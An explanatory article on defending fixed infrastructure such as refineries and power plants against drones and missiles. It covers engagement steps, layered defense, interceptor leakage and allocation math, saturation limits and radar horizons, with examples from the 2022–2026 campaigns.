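# Air and missile defense of fixed infrastructure and its cost-exchange problem

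## Fixed sites, the weapons used against them and the layers of defense

Air and missile defense means detecting drones, missiles and aircraft in flight and stopping them before they reach their targets. Fixed infrastructure, such as a power plant, refinery, air base or data center, is harder to defend because it can't move and anyone can find its coordinates in satellite imagery. The defender has to guard it every night because the attacker chooses when to strike and how many weapons to send. Attackers also now have long-range drones that cost far less than most of the missiles used to shoot them down. Analysts call this imbalance the cost-exchange problem and measure it with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spends to send it.

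By the fourth day of the 2026 Iran war, Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, according to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Launches then fell steeply, though not everywhere at once. Kuwait reported a resurgence on day 15, and Saudi Arabia saw few attacks at first but many more after day 7. Nearly 70 percent of the drones and missiles Saudi Arabia reported intercepting in the first three weeks were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or for particular oil facilities. The first week's attacks were therefore a poor guide to the defenses a Saudi oil field would need in the second. For comparison, Russia has routinely sent as many as 700 drones and missiles a day at Ukraine.

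The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) separates active defense, which destroys or diverts the incoming weapon, from passive defense, which tries to limit the effects of a hit. Its passive measures include camouflage, hardening, dispersion, redundancy, mobility and reconstitution (getting a damaged force working again). A refinery cannot move, and camouflage does little for a plant whose location is already known. That leaves its owner with walls, spare capacity and repair crews. Another option is to destroy the launchers before they fire. CSIS notes that Israel's military reported disabling 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by day 16. Such strikes require an air force and a decision to go to war, which are outside a power station operator's control.

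### The weapons

The 2012 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-01* divided air and missile threats into air-breathing threats, meaning aircraft and cruise missiles, and ballistic missiles. The distinction still holds because air-breathing engines keep weapons inside the atmosphere and fairly slow, while ballistic missiles can leave the atmosphere and reenter it very fast. But cheap drones have since become so numerous that defenders plan for them separately.

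A one-way attack drone is a slow, cheap, long-range drone that destroys itself on its target. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia also builds. A small propeller engine drives it at about 180 km/h for well over 1,000 km, at altitudes from under a hundred meters to a few kilometers, with a warhead of 50 kg or more. It needs more than eight hours to reach a target 1,500 km away, which gives defenders a lot of time. Almost anything that can reach the drone can destroy it, including a fighter, a helicopter, a heavy machine gun on a truck or another drone. Electronic warfare, which jams or deceives a weapon's radio links, satellite navigation or sensors, can send it off course. The hard part is finding a small, low-flying object that can look like a light aircraft or a large bird on radar, and doing it many times in one night.

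A cruise missile flies under power in the atmosphere, often very low. Most have a jet engine, travel at 800 to 900 km/h some 30 to 100 meters above the ground, carry several hundred kilograms of explosive and can cover anything from a few hundred to about 2,500 km. How much warning the defender gets depends mostly on the curve of the Earth. With the usual allowance for the way air bends radar waves, a radar can detect a target out to roughly

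d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where d is in kilometers and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in meters. Put the radar on a 10-meter mast and the missile at 50 meters, and d comes to 42 km, which the missile covers in three minutes. Put the same radar in an aircraft at 4,000 meters and d rises to about 290 km, or twenty minutes. (A Shahed at 100 meters would cross the mast's horizon 54 km out, but it would need eighteen minutes to arrive.) Fighters and most surface-to-air missiles can bring a cruise missile down. Guns get a few seconds at the end.

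A ballistic missile burns its rocket motor for a minute or two, then follows a mostly unpowered path and comes down at very high speed. Simple projectile arithmetic gives its speed, height and flight time. To travel 1,500 km, somewhat more than the distance from western Iran to Israel, it needs a speed of about 4 km a second when the motor stops. It climbs to between 300 and 400 km and lands ten to twelve minutes after launch. A missile fired 300 km across the Gulf peaks below 100 km and lands in four or five minutes. The first warning usually comes from satellites that detect the heat of the launch, and U.S. Air Force doctrine assumes that detection and warning of ballistic attack will normally come from outside the theater. A small state that buys its own launchers may therefore still depend on others for warning. Few interceptors (missiles, drones or projectiles that a defender fires to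 destroy an incoming weapon) are fast enough to stop a ballistic missile, and jammers and machine guns are useless against one.

CSIS found that U.S. and Gulf forces fired Patriot missiles at ballistic and cruise missiles but generally not at drones. Against drones, the Gulf states used helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and short-range ground systems. U.S. forces also have weapons made to shoot down drones: Coyote and Roadrunner, which are small interceptors, and APKWS, a kit that turns an unguided rocket into a guided one.

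### One engagement, step by step

In this example, a cruise missile flies at an altitude of 50 meters toward a power station. One short-range missile battery stands beside the station, with its radar on a 10-meter mast. The timings are illustrative, but the order of events is the same for any system.

*Detect.* The missile comes over the horizon at 42 km and the radar picks up an echo. The station has just under three minutes.

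*Track.* A single echo could come from anything. The software needs several in a row to work out a course and speed, which takes perhaps ten seconds.

*Identify.* The crew must decide what the object is. It can query the object's transponder, compare its track with flight plans and consider its speed and height. Mistakes are easy to make under pressure. On December 4, 2026, the pilot of a U.S. F-16 ejected over the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting" by another U.S. aircraft, according to a preliminary military assessment in ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iranian drones and missiles had been in the air shortly before. One precaution is to ban flights over a site. The Federal Aviation Administration does this at two U.S. ballistic missile submarine bases, partly so that guards can tell more easily when an aircraft is hostile, as the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air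 Bases* (2025) explains.

*Assign.* Someone with the authority matches a weapon to the target, ideally so that two batteries do not fire at one intruder while another flies past. In a U.S. theater of war, the authority to identify, commit and engage starts with a single area air defense commander, and the U.S. Air Force wants it delegated to the lowest practical level. The Air Force warns that inside the United States, coordination among local, state and federal agencies can slow the whole sequence unless they plan for it. If identifying and assigning together take thirty seconds, the missile is now 33 km away.

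*Fire.* An interceptor that averages 700 meters a second meets the missile about 35 seconds later, some 24 km from the station.

To assess the shot, the crew checks on radar whether the missile has broken up or is still coming, which takes about ten seconds. If the shot missed, a second interceptor can meet the missile at around 17 km, and there is still time for a third.

A ballistic missile is easy to identify because nothing else comes down at 2 km a second. But a Patriot battery can reach it only over roughly the last few tens of kilometers of its fall, and the missile covers 25 km in about twelve seconds. That is too little time for a crew to fire, check whether the interceptor hit, and fire again, so crews often launch two interceptors at once. To get a second independent try, the defender needs another system that can reach the missile earlier and higher up.

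### The layers

Layered defense means several defenses in succession, each engaging what the one before it missed. The ranges below are round figures from general published descriptions, and they vary with the interceptor version and the target.

| Layer | Systems | What they engage | Approximate reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | THAAD (U.S.); Arrow 2 and Arrow 3 (Israel) | Ballistic missiles, in the upper atmosphere or in space | THAAD: 40 to 150 km up and about 200 km out; Arrow 3: above 100 km | Cannot engage drones or cruise missiles, which fly far below |
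| Middle | Patriot (U.S.); David's Sling (Israel and U.S.) | Ballistic missiles near the end of their fall; cruise missiles; aircraft | Tens of km against ballistic missiles; 100 km or more against aircraft | Can hit drones, but at a high price per shot |
| Lower | Iron Dome (Israel); NASAMS (Norway and U.S.) | Drones and cruise missiles; for Iron Dome, also short-range rockets | A few km to a few tens of km | No real answer to longer-range ballistic missiles |
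| Close | Guns, interceptor drones, jammers | Drones; some guns also engage cruise missiles | Guns 1 to 4 km; jammers a few km; interceptor drones often 10 km or more | Each unit covers very little ground |

The U.S. Navy's SM-3, which ships fire at ballistic missiles in space, is in the top layer with Arrow 3. Which layers can engage a weapon depends on its path. A missile from Iran toward Israel spends minutes in space, so Arrow 3 or SM-3 can try to intercept it first, then Arrow 2 or THAAD, then David's Sling or Patriot. A missile fired the short distance across the Gulf may never rise high enough for an interceptor that works only in space. Drones fly below the upper layer, so a country with excellent missile defenses may have only the systems in the bottom rows of the table to use against them.

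The layers also have to share information, or the lower ones will waste shots on missiles that the upper ones have already destroyed. Frank Rose, a former U.S. assistant secretary of state who worked on missile defense in the Gulf, argues in Defense One's *The US built up its missile defenses* (2026) that the defenses held in the first days of the 2026 war because they had linked radars and shared early-warning data. He writes that "integrated architectures outperform isolated systems." Rose was writing within days of the first launches, about a project he had helped to build. The mechanism he describes is sound, but he does not compare these defenses with those of a country that fought without such links.

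### Point defense and area defense

Point defense is the short-range defense of one site. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a missile unit or an electronic jammer placed to protect an airfield. Area defense covers a whole region. The same equipment can do either, depending on the threat. A Patriot battery can defend a region against aircraft at medium height, but it protects only the ground fairly close to its launchers against a ballistic missile, which makes it much closer to a point defense.

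That shrinkage forces commanders to rank the sites they want to protect. Suppose that one battery protects a circle 20 km in radius against ballistic missiles, or about 1,260 square kilometers. Kuwait would need at least fifteen batteries to cover its territory and Ukraine about 480, before any allowance for overlap. No country owns close to 480. In U.S. practice, a critical asset list sets out what the force would like to protect, and a defended asset list sets out the sites that the available air defenses will actually cover. Commanders assign theater-level weapons such as Patriot to sites on the defended asset list, but they can give shorter-range systems, such as the Phalanx gun or counter-drone equipment, to sites that are not on it.

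Even air bases cannot count on other forces to defend them. The U.S. Air Force tells commanders of dispersed units not to assume that defenses from the rest of the joint force "will be available or sufficient," and to plan on using their own. It tried this on a small scale from 1984 to 1996, when it trained some of its security police to fire shoulder-launched Stinger missiles and deployed them only to two bases in South Korea. *No Base Is Safe*, an article from the Air Force's university, finds that the mobile air defenses the Army is buying could protect forward air bases, but that without deliberate planning they may never arrive at the same place as the Air Force units that need them, or answer to the same commander. If two branches of one military can fail to coordinate in this way, a privately owned refinery or data center has even less assurance of military protection.

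### The campaigns

Most of the public evidence on how these defenses perform comes from a handful of campaigns since 2022. The Iran war is the hard one to count because it has no clear end. A tally that stops at the April ceasefire omits Iran's June attacks on U.S. forces in Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan and everything after July 8, when there was what the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 24, 2026* (2026) calls a "resumption of war." The 2026 dates below, up to July, follow Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026).

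- October 2022 onward: Russia attacks Ukraine's power system with drones and missiles.
- Early 2024 onward: Ukraine sends long-range drones against Russian refineries, a campaign still under way in summer 2026.
- April 13–14, 2024: Iran attacks Israel with drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles.
- October 1, 2024: Iran attacks Israel again, this time with ballistic missiles alone.
- June 13–24, 2025: Israel and Iran fight a twelve-day war, and Iran also fires at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar.
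- February 28, 2026: the United States and Israel attack Iran, which fires on Israel, U.S. bases and neighboring states.
- April 8, 2026: the United States and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire, later extended and often broken.
- June 18, 2026: the two governments sign a memorandum that opens 60 days of talks.
- July 8, 2026: the United States strikes 80 targets in Iran, and Iran attacks U.S. military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait.
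- December 7, 2026: talks are stalled and strikes continue below the intensity of the war's first weeks, ABC News reports.

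## How many attackers get through: the arithmetic of leakage

Governments usually describe how their defenses did in these campaigns with an interception rate, the share of incoming weapons they stopped. The share that gets through is the leakage rate, and each weapon that gets through is a leaker. If 50 weapons are heading for a power station, even a defense that stops 96 percent of them lets two through on average, and it stops all 50 in only about one attack in eight.

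These figures come from a short calculation that Wilkening (1999), working at Stanford, set out in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* to determine the performance that planned U.S. missile defenses would need. He was writing about ballistic missiles, but the arithmetic is the same for any type of weapon.

### From one shot to fifty weapons

Start with the single-shot kill probability, k, which is the chance that one interceptor destroys its target. If k is 0.8, a shot fails 20 percent of the time. Two shots at the same weapon both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time, provided that a miss by one says nothing about the other. With n shots, all n have to fail for the weapon to survive, so the chance of destroying it is

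1 − (1 − k)ⁿ.

The defender can only fire at something it has found. Let P be the chance that the defense detects the weapon, tracks it accurately, recognizes it as a threat and gets the data to the launchers. The chance of destroying any one weapon is then

K = P × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ].

Suppose that W weapons arrive and the defense has the same chance K of stopping each one. The probability that it stops all of them is K^W, and the average number of leakers is W × (1 − K).

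The table shows the results for 50 weapons and k = 0.8, first with perfect tracking and then with tracking that succeeds 95 percent of the time.

| Shots at each weapon | Interceptors fired, perfect tracking | Average leakers, perfect tracking | Chance of no leakers, perfect tracking | Average leakers, 95% tracking | Chance of no leakers, 95% tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | under 0.01% | 12 | under 0.01% |
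| 2 | 100 | 2 | 13% | 4.4 | 1% |
| 3 | 150 | 0.4 | 67% | 2.9 | 5% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.08 | 92% | 2.6 | 7% |
| No limit | – | 0 | 100% | 2.5 | 8% |

With perfect tracking and two shots at each weapon, K is 0.96. The most likely outcomes are one leaker and two leakers, at about 27 percent each, and four or more get through 14 percent of the time. A third shot at every weapon uses 50 more interceptors and stops only 1.6 more weapons on average, but it raises the chance of stopping all of them from 13 to 67 percent. Whether the third shot is worthwhile depends on how much damage one hit does. Wilkening asked for no leakers because he was worried about nuclear, chemical and biological warheads. The owner of a refinery facing drones with 50 kg of explosive might care more about the average number that get through.

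K is the chance of stopping one weapon, and K^W is the chance of stopping all W weapons in a raid. The two are easy to confuse. In December 2010 Lt. Gen. Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the U.S. Missile Defense Agency, told a House committee that the chance of intercepting a single missile fired from Tehran at New York was "well in the high 90s." He added that it would take more than seven missiles at once to lower that number. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a post on the blog Mostly Missile Defense, calculates how reliable each interceptor would have to be for his testimony to hold. If each interceptor works 60 percent of the time, firing four at each missile gives about a 97.5 percent chance of stopping one missile, but only about an 83 percent chance of stopping all seven. To stop all seven with 97.5 percent confidence, each interceptor would have to work 75 percent of the time. The success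 rate in the five tests to that date was between 40 and 60 percent, depending on what one counts as a success.

A larger raid also requires more interceptors per weapon. If the attacker sends 100 weapons instead of 50 and the defender still fires three interceptors at each, the chance of no leakers falls from 67 to 45 percent. To restore it to 67 percent, the defender needs 363 interceptors, well over twice the original 150.

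These estimates depend on k, the probability that a single shot destroys its target, which nobody outside the militaries concerned knows well. PIR Center (2026), a Russian think tank, notes that analysts usually put the Patriot's figure between 0.6 and 0.9, and that there have been few realistic tests. In the 50-weapon example with two shots at each weapon, an average of 8 would get through at k = 0.6 and 0.5 at k = 0.9. Wilkening puts the Patriot's real kill probability in the 1991 Gulf War much lower, at 0.09 to 0.25 or possibly less, because Iraq's badly built missiles broke up and swerved as they fell. At 0.09 to 0.25, two shots at each weapon would let through 28 to 41 of the 50 on average.

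The value of 0.8 used here is plausible for a good interceptor under favorable conditions. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) estimates that in the 2026 war, defenders fired about 60 South Korean Cheongung-II interceptors at roughly 30 targets and stopped about 29, which fits a k of around 0.82. This is weak confirmation, because the estimate of 30 targets assumes two shots at each.

### Failures that more interceptors cannot fix

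If a defense has a 95 percent chance of tracking each of 50 incoming weapons, its chance of stopping all of them cannot exceed 8 percent (0.95^50 = 0.077). More interceptors cannot raise that limit, because they are no help against a weapon the defense never finds. To have even an 80 percent chance of stopping all 50, the defense has to track each weapon successfully more than 99.5 percent of the time, however good its interceptors are.

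Wilkening uses the term "common-mode failure" for anything that spoils every shot at a target. His examples are a radar that doesn't detect the target, software that misclassifies a warhead as a decoy, and a command system that fails to pass the track to the interceptors.

The best-documented case is from Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where a Scud missile hit a U.S. Army barracks on February 25, 1991 and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, traced the failure to the way the Patriot's computer kept time. The computer counted in tenths of a second and lost a little precision whenever it converted the count for use in a calculation, and the error grew the longer the system ran. After 100 hours the error was a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for the Scud 687 meters from the right place. The battery therefore didn't track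 the missile and never fired. Israeli users had sent the Army data on the problem two weeks earlier. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The Army warned its crews about "very long run times" but didn't tell them how long that was, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

The fault can also be in the interceptors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a U.S. test that reportedly failed because of a battery problem that apparently affected all of that system's interceptors. Earlier tests had not revealed the problem because their conditions were gentler. Until someone finds such a fault, an estimate of k from past tests will be too high, and firing four interceptors at a time will help less than the formula implies.

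*Notes on Firing Theory* (Washburn, 2000), a set of teaching notes from the Naval Postgraduate School, describes a milder version. Some aiming errors vary randomly from shot to shot, and firing more shots averages them out. Others, such as those from a misaligned launcher or a wrong target position, affect every shot alike, so the shots land close together in the wrong place. When shots share an error like this, the benefit of a second shot lies between zero and the formula's answer.

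The formula also leaves out how many weapons a single failure affects. Wilkening applies P to each weapon separately, as if the radar lost track of each one independently. The Dhahran fault would have blinded that battery to every incoming weapon. Suppose a defense works normally on 95 percent of nights and not at all on the other 5 percent. With two shots at each of 50 weapons, the average number of leakers is still 4.4, as in the table. The chance of a clean night rises from 1 percent to 12 percent, but on one night in twenty all 50 weapons get through. Two defenses with the same average leakage can therefore need different backups. A site that loses a few transformers every time needs spares, while a site that faces a small chance of losing everything needs a second defense that doesn't share the fault.

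### Firing all at once or looking first

In the calculations so far, the crew fires every shot before knowing whether any has hit. Analysts call this a barrage. The alternative is shoot-look-shoot, in which the crew fires once at each incoming weapon, checks the results and fires again only at those it missed.

In the example, a barrage of two shots at each of 50 weapons uses 100 interceptors and lets two weapons through on average. If the crew can look between shots, it fires 50, hits 40 on average, and then fires ten more, so it gets the same expected result with 60 interceptors. With time for a second look, it fires two more on average, for a total of 62, and the chance that nothing gets through rises to 67 percent, which takes 150 interceptors in a barrage. A crew that could keep looking and firing without limit would use an average of 1/k shots per kill, as Washburn notes, or 1.25 here.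 The 60 is also an average, and sometimes more than ten of the first shots will miss, but 65 interceptors would be enough in 97 percent of cases.

The crew must also decide how many interceptors to fire at each incoming weapon before the first look. Wilkening shows that if k is 0.8 and there is one chance to look, the crew should start with one interceptor per weapon unless it is prepared to fire seven or more at each in total. The threshold is lower for less reliable interceptors, falling to four when k is 0.5.

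Checking the result of the first shot is useful only if the crew can tell a hit from a miss. If the crew mistakes one miss in ten for a hit, one of the ten surviving weapons gets no second shot, and the expected number of leakers rises from 2 to 2.8.

Checking the result of one shot before firing the next also takes time. The cruise missile in the earlier example left enough time for two or three shots, and a slow drone leaves more. A ballistic missile near the end of its fall leaves no time to check, so Wilkening assumes that the lowest layer of a missile defense has to fire in a barrage. Even slow weapons may leave no time to check if 50 arrive together, because crews and radars can handle only so many at once.

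Waiting for the result of the first shot also shrinks the area that one battery can protect, since the second interceptor has less time to travel. For a defense of the continental United States, Wilkening found that this eliminated the savings, because one site firing in a barrage could cover the country, while shoot-look-shoot would typically need four to nine sites, each with its own interceptors. A battery that guards a single power station doesn't have to cover a whole region, so it should lose less by waiting.

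Defenders generally fire about two interceptors at each incoming projectile, according to Middle East Eye, and Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* assumes 2.5 for each Iranian ballistic missile in 2026. Kyiv Post, citing The Times, quotes a Ukrainian officer who was "astonished" by reports that Gulf crews were firing as many as eight Patriots at one target, sometimes a cheap drone. At k = 0.8, four shots destroy the target 99.84 percent of the time. Firing four more at each of 50 weapons would use 200 extra interceptors and stop, on average, less than a tenth of one additional weapon. Eight shots would make some sense to a crew that believed k was closer to 0.3, because eight would then destroy the target 94 percent of the time. But if k is that low because the interceptors share a fault, most of the eight will miss together.

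### How layers multiply

A weapon that has to pass two defenses gets through only if both fail. If the upper layer lets through a share L₁ of the weapons and the lower layer a share L₂ of those that reach it, together they let through L₁ × L₂. In Wilkening's example, two layers that each stop 97 percent of the warheads that reach them together stop 99.9 percent, enough to block all of 100 warheads about nine times in ten.

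In the 50-weapon example, each layer fires two shots at every weapon that reaches it and lets through 4 percent. Adding a second layer behind the first cuts total leakage to 0.16 percent and raises the chance of stopping all 50 weapons from 13 to 92 percent. Firing four shots at each weapon in a single barrage would give the same protection, but layering is much cheaper. It takes about 104 interceptors instead of 200, because the lower layer fires only at the weapons the upper one missed, which is two on average.

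Multiplying the layers' leakage rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. If each layer has its own radar that tracks 95 percent of weapons, and the two radars miss weapons independently, the layers together have a 68 percent chance of stopping all 50. If both layers depend on the same radar, any weapon it misses passes both, and the chance falls to 7 percent with the same interceptors and launchers.

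Even a slight correlation between the layers' failures can matter. Wilkening calculated what an upper layer of THAAD or ship-based interceptors and a lower layer of Patriots would need to have an even chance of stopping all 100 warheads in an attack. His answer holds only if errors common to both layers stay below about 0.1 percent, and he notes that there are few ways to test for such errors under realistic wartime conditions. Sharing radar data between the layers saves interceptors but also gives the layers more ways to fail together. An owner who wants the full benefit of a second layer should ask what sensors it would still have, and who would command it, if the first layer lost its radar.

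### Spreading the shots

The formulas assume that two or three interceptors are fired at every weapon, which takes coordination. If 100 interceptors each picked one of the 50 weapons at random, six or seven weapons would have none fired at them, while others would have four or five. About ten weapons would get through, compared with two if the interceptors were split evenly. Firing only 50 interceptors, one at each weapon, would do as well.

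Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves that spreading the shots as evenly as possible gives the fewest leakers on average, when all the interceptors are alike, all the threats are alike and everything goes up in one salvo. The proof swaps one shot at a time. Suppose that one weapon has a shots coming at it and another has b, where a is at least b + 2. Move one shot from the first weapon to the other. The first weapon's chance of surviving goes up by

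k × (1 − k)^(a−1),

and the other weapon's chance goes down by

k × (1 − k)^b.

Since a − 1 is larger than b, the rise is smaller than the fall, and the expected number of leakers drops. Repeating this step improves any uneven plan until the numbers of shots at any two weapons differ by at most one. With k = 0.8, three shots at one weapon and one at another leave 0.208 expected leakers, while two at each leave 0.08.

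When there are fewer interceptors than weapons, the same swap shows that the defender should not assign a second interceptor to one weapon while another has none. (Hong proves this case differently.) In Hong's example, with ten weapons, 21 interceptors and k = 0.8, an even spread misses 3.7 percent of the weapons and a random one misses 17.4 percent. Washburn's notes, which predate the proof, recommend an even spread for a defender who wants to destroy as many attackers as possible.

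According to Washburn, when weapons arrive one after another, an even spread of interceptors is still best if the defender knows how many weapons are coming. If not, it may be better to fire more interceptors at the early ones. A defender with 100 interceptors who fires two at each weapon can expect 0.8 leakers if the raid ends after 20 weapons and 2 if it runs to 50. Firing three at each of the first 20 and spreading the rest over whatever follows lowers the expected number to 0.16 if the raid stops at 20, but raises it to 4.6 if all 50 come. The right choice depends on how likely the defender thinks a long raid is and whether it will need the leftover interceptors for later attacks.

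### What a site is worth

Hong counts every leaker the same. A defender would rather lose an empty warehouse than the only transformer station feeding a city. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, puts the value of the sites into the calculation. Norkin works at the Glushkov Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv. For each site he takes its value c, the number of attackers a heading for it, the number of defensive units x assigned to it and the cost b of each unit spent. The defender chooses x at every site to make this sum, added up over all the sites, as small as possible:

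c × [1 − (1 − (1 − k)^x)^a] + b × x.

The part in square brackets is the chance of at least one hit, which equals one minus Wilkening's K^W when tracking is perfect. The model therefore counts both the expected damage and the means used up to prevent it as the defender's losses. Norkin counts x once per site even though each attacker faces all x units, which suits guns that can engage one attacker after another. If x is instead the number of missiles fired at each attacker, the cost should be b × a × x, as in the example below.

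Suppose all 50 weapons are heading for one plant, k is 0.8 and a single hit destroys it. If the plant is worth less than about 217 times the price of an interceptor, the cheapest course is to fire nothing and accept the loss. Above that value, firing four interceptors at every weapon is cheapest, and above about 820 times the price, firing five is. Firing two or three at each weapon is never cheapest. Two each would take 100 interceptors, and the plant would still be lost 87 percent of the time.

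This all-or-nothing result comes from the assumption that one hit destroys everything, but many real sites lose value with each hit. If each leaker does separate damage, a first shot at it pays for itself when that damage exceeds 1.25 times the price of an interceptor, a second when it exceeds 6.25 times, and a third when it exceeds about 31 times. A planner who gets this assumption wrong could be wrong about whether to defend the site at all, so the planner should work out how the plant fails before considering missiles.

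Norkin also lets the defender assign probabilities to several possible attack plans and minimize the average loss over all of them. Another version, for a defender who can't agree on what its sites are worth, drops the values and maximizes the chance of stopping everything. Computing is no obstacle, since a laptop solved the paper's one numerical example, a related problem with 14 targets and 65 weapons of three kinds, in under a fifth of a second. The hard part is finding believable numbers for c and k, and the paper has no data on either from the war.

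### Leaving some sites uncovered

If a weak defense of one plant is a waste, a defender with several plants and too few interceptors should consider leaving some plants undefended. Under this policy, called preferential defense, the defender uses its interceptors only to protect certain sites. The opposite policy, subtractive defense, is to shoot down as many weapons as possible regardless of their targets.

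Suppose the 50 weapons are aimed at five equally valuable plants, ten at each, and one hit closes a plant. The defender has 60 interceptors and must fire them in one barrage. Hong's even spread fires one interceptor at every weapon and a second interceptor at ten of them. About 8 weapons get through, but they are scattered over all five plants, so only 0.8 plants survive on average. If the defender instead fires two interceptors at each weapon heading for three of the plants and ignores the other 20 weapons, about 21 get through, but two plants survive on average. The second plan saves more plants despite having a much lower interception rate, which is the usual measure of a defense.

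With 100 interceptors, however, firing two shots at every weapon saves 3.3 plants on average, more than any plan that abandons a plant.

Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, found that the switch from defending every site to defending only some can be abrupt. Their example has ten equally valuable sites, a kill probability of 0.8 and two interceptors for every incoming weapon. With 12 weapons heading for each site, the best plan is to defend all ten. With 13, the defender does best to fire three interceptors at each weapon heading for six of the sites, two at each weapon heading for a seventh, and none in defense of the other three. At that point, this plan saves only about a tenth of a site more, on average, than spreading the interceptors evenly, but the gain grows as the attack gets heavier or interceptors run short.

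To do this during an attack, the defender has to know where each weapon will land. Hosein and Athans conclude that without this knowledge, the defender can do no better than subtractive defense. Radar can predict the impact point of a ballistic missile quite well, because the missile mostly just falls. Drones and cruise missiles can turn, so it may be hard to predict their target from their course an hour before impact.

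Commanders can make part of the choice beforehand by deciding where to put the batteries, which is in effect what a defended asset list does. But they then have to guess where the attack will come, and an attacker who learns which sites are undefended can target those. Middle East Eye reported in 2026 that a shortage of interceptors could force the Gulf states to choose which targets to defend.

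## How an attack overloads or goes around a defense

In the formulas above, the defense has the same chance of stopping each weapon whether ten arrive or a hundred. A real battery can't maintain that chance as the raid grows, because it can guide only so many interceptors at once, its launchers hold a fixed number, and it has to use them between detecting the raid and the weapons landing. When it has no guidance capacity, interceptors, or time left, every further weapon gets through. An attacker can also go around the defense by flying below the radar's view or approaching from a side the radar doesn't cover, or can attack the radar itself.

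### How many shots fit into two minutes

A guidance channel is the share of a radar's capacity that one interceptor takes up while the battery steers it to a target. If the whole raid arrives together, then

engagements possible = guidance channels × window ÷ time per engagement,

where the window is the time left for shooting once the crew has identified the targets.

Published figures for the Patriot allow a rough estimate. Its radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), but steering interceptors takes up more capacity than tracking. Defence Database's *MIM-104 Patriot*, an unofficial reference page, lists a limit of nine PAC-2 interceptors at a time for an older Patriot radar. The newer PAC-3 carries its own radar for the last part of its flight, so its limit may well be higher. CSIS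 estimated that the defenders of a Saudi oil plant in 2019 would have had two minutes at most to respond. If identifying targets and assigning weapons takes 30 seconds of that, and each interceptor needs 45 seconds to fly out and for the crew to check the result, the battery gets 9 × 90 ÷ 45 = 18 shots.

The table shows what 18 shots achieve if the crew spreads them evenly, tracking is perfect and k, the single-shot kill probability, is 0.8.

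| Weapons in the raid | Shots at each | Average leakers | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 2 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 18 | 1 | 3.6 | 20% |
| 36 | 1 at half of them | 21.6 | 60% |
| 72 | 1 at a quarter of them | 57.6 | 80% |

A raid of 36 weapons produces sixty times as many leakers as a raid of 9. The battery stops an average of 14.4 weapons in any raid of more than 18. More interceptors would not change any figure in the table, but a second battery with its own radar would cut the leakers in the 36-weapon raid from 21.6 to 7.2.

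Large raids also take away the advantage of shoot-look-shoot. Against nine weapons, the crew can fire nine interceptors, check which weapons survived, and fire the other nine at those, which cuts the average number of leakers from 0.4 to about 0.02. Against 18 weapons, the crew needs the other nine interceptors for weapons it hasn't fired at yet.

The number of missiles loaded on the launchers also limits a battery. A typical battery has six to eight launchers, each holding up to four PAC-2s or twelve of the current PAC-3 MSE, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. Six launchers therefore hold 24 PAC-2s, and a raid that draws 18 shots leaves six for the next one. Doubling the time for shooting to three minutes would allow 36 engagements, but the battery would run out after 24. A crane truck replaces the spent canisters, as Wikipedia's *MIM-104 Patriot* describes, and no crew can finish reloading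 during a two-minute raid.

Automation could shorten each engagement, and the Patriot has a fully automatic mode. But the U.S. Army stopped using it because of friendly-fire incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a person still approves each launch. Crowded skies cause mistakes even when people make the decisions. Cicurel (2026) recounts in *The Eroding Shield* that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three U.S. F-15E fighters on March 1, 2026, during the heaviest Iranian fire. Cicurel works at JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes U.S.-Israeli military cooperation, and was writing in the war's first month.

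Iran launched over 430 ballistic missiles on the first day but spread its fire over more than a dozen countries. Cicurel thinks this is one reason it couldn't consistently overpower any of them. That fits the arithmetic, but it's a weak test because nobody saw what the same weapons would have done against one country.

### The radar horizon

The earlier formula for the radar horizon, d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), comes from geometry. By Pythagoras, the horizon seen from a height h is about √(2Rh) away, where R is the radius of the Earth. To allow for the bending of radar waves, engineers set R to about 8,500 km, a third more than its true value. With h in meters, the horizon distance is then 4.12 × √h kilometers. The formula adds the radar's horizon distance to the target's.

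The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) considered raising the radar in its study of how to defend the United States against cruise missiles. Breaking Defense's *Costs Of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021) lists the heights CBO assumed and how many radars of each kind would form an unbroken ring around the contiguous states. The table applies the formula to those heights for a missile flying at 850 km/h at 300 feet (91 meters). The first row adds a radar on a short mast for comparison.

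| Radar | Height | Horizon distance | Warning time | Needed for the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mast at the site | 10 m | 52 km | under 4 minutes | – |
| Tower, including high ground | 213 m (700 ft) | 100 km | 7 minutes | 150 sites |
| Tethered balloon | 3,048 m (10,000 ft) | 267 km | 19 minutes | 50 sites, 75 balloons |
| Radar aircraft | 9,144 m (30,000 ft) | 433 km | 31 minutes | 31 orbits, 124 aircraft |
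| High-altitude drone | 18,288 m (60,000 ft) | 597 km | 42 minutes | 23 orbits, 64 drones |

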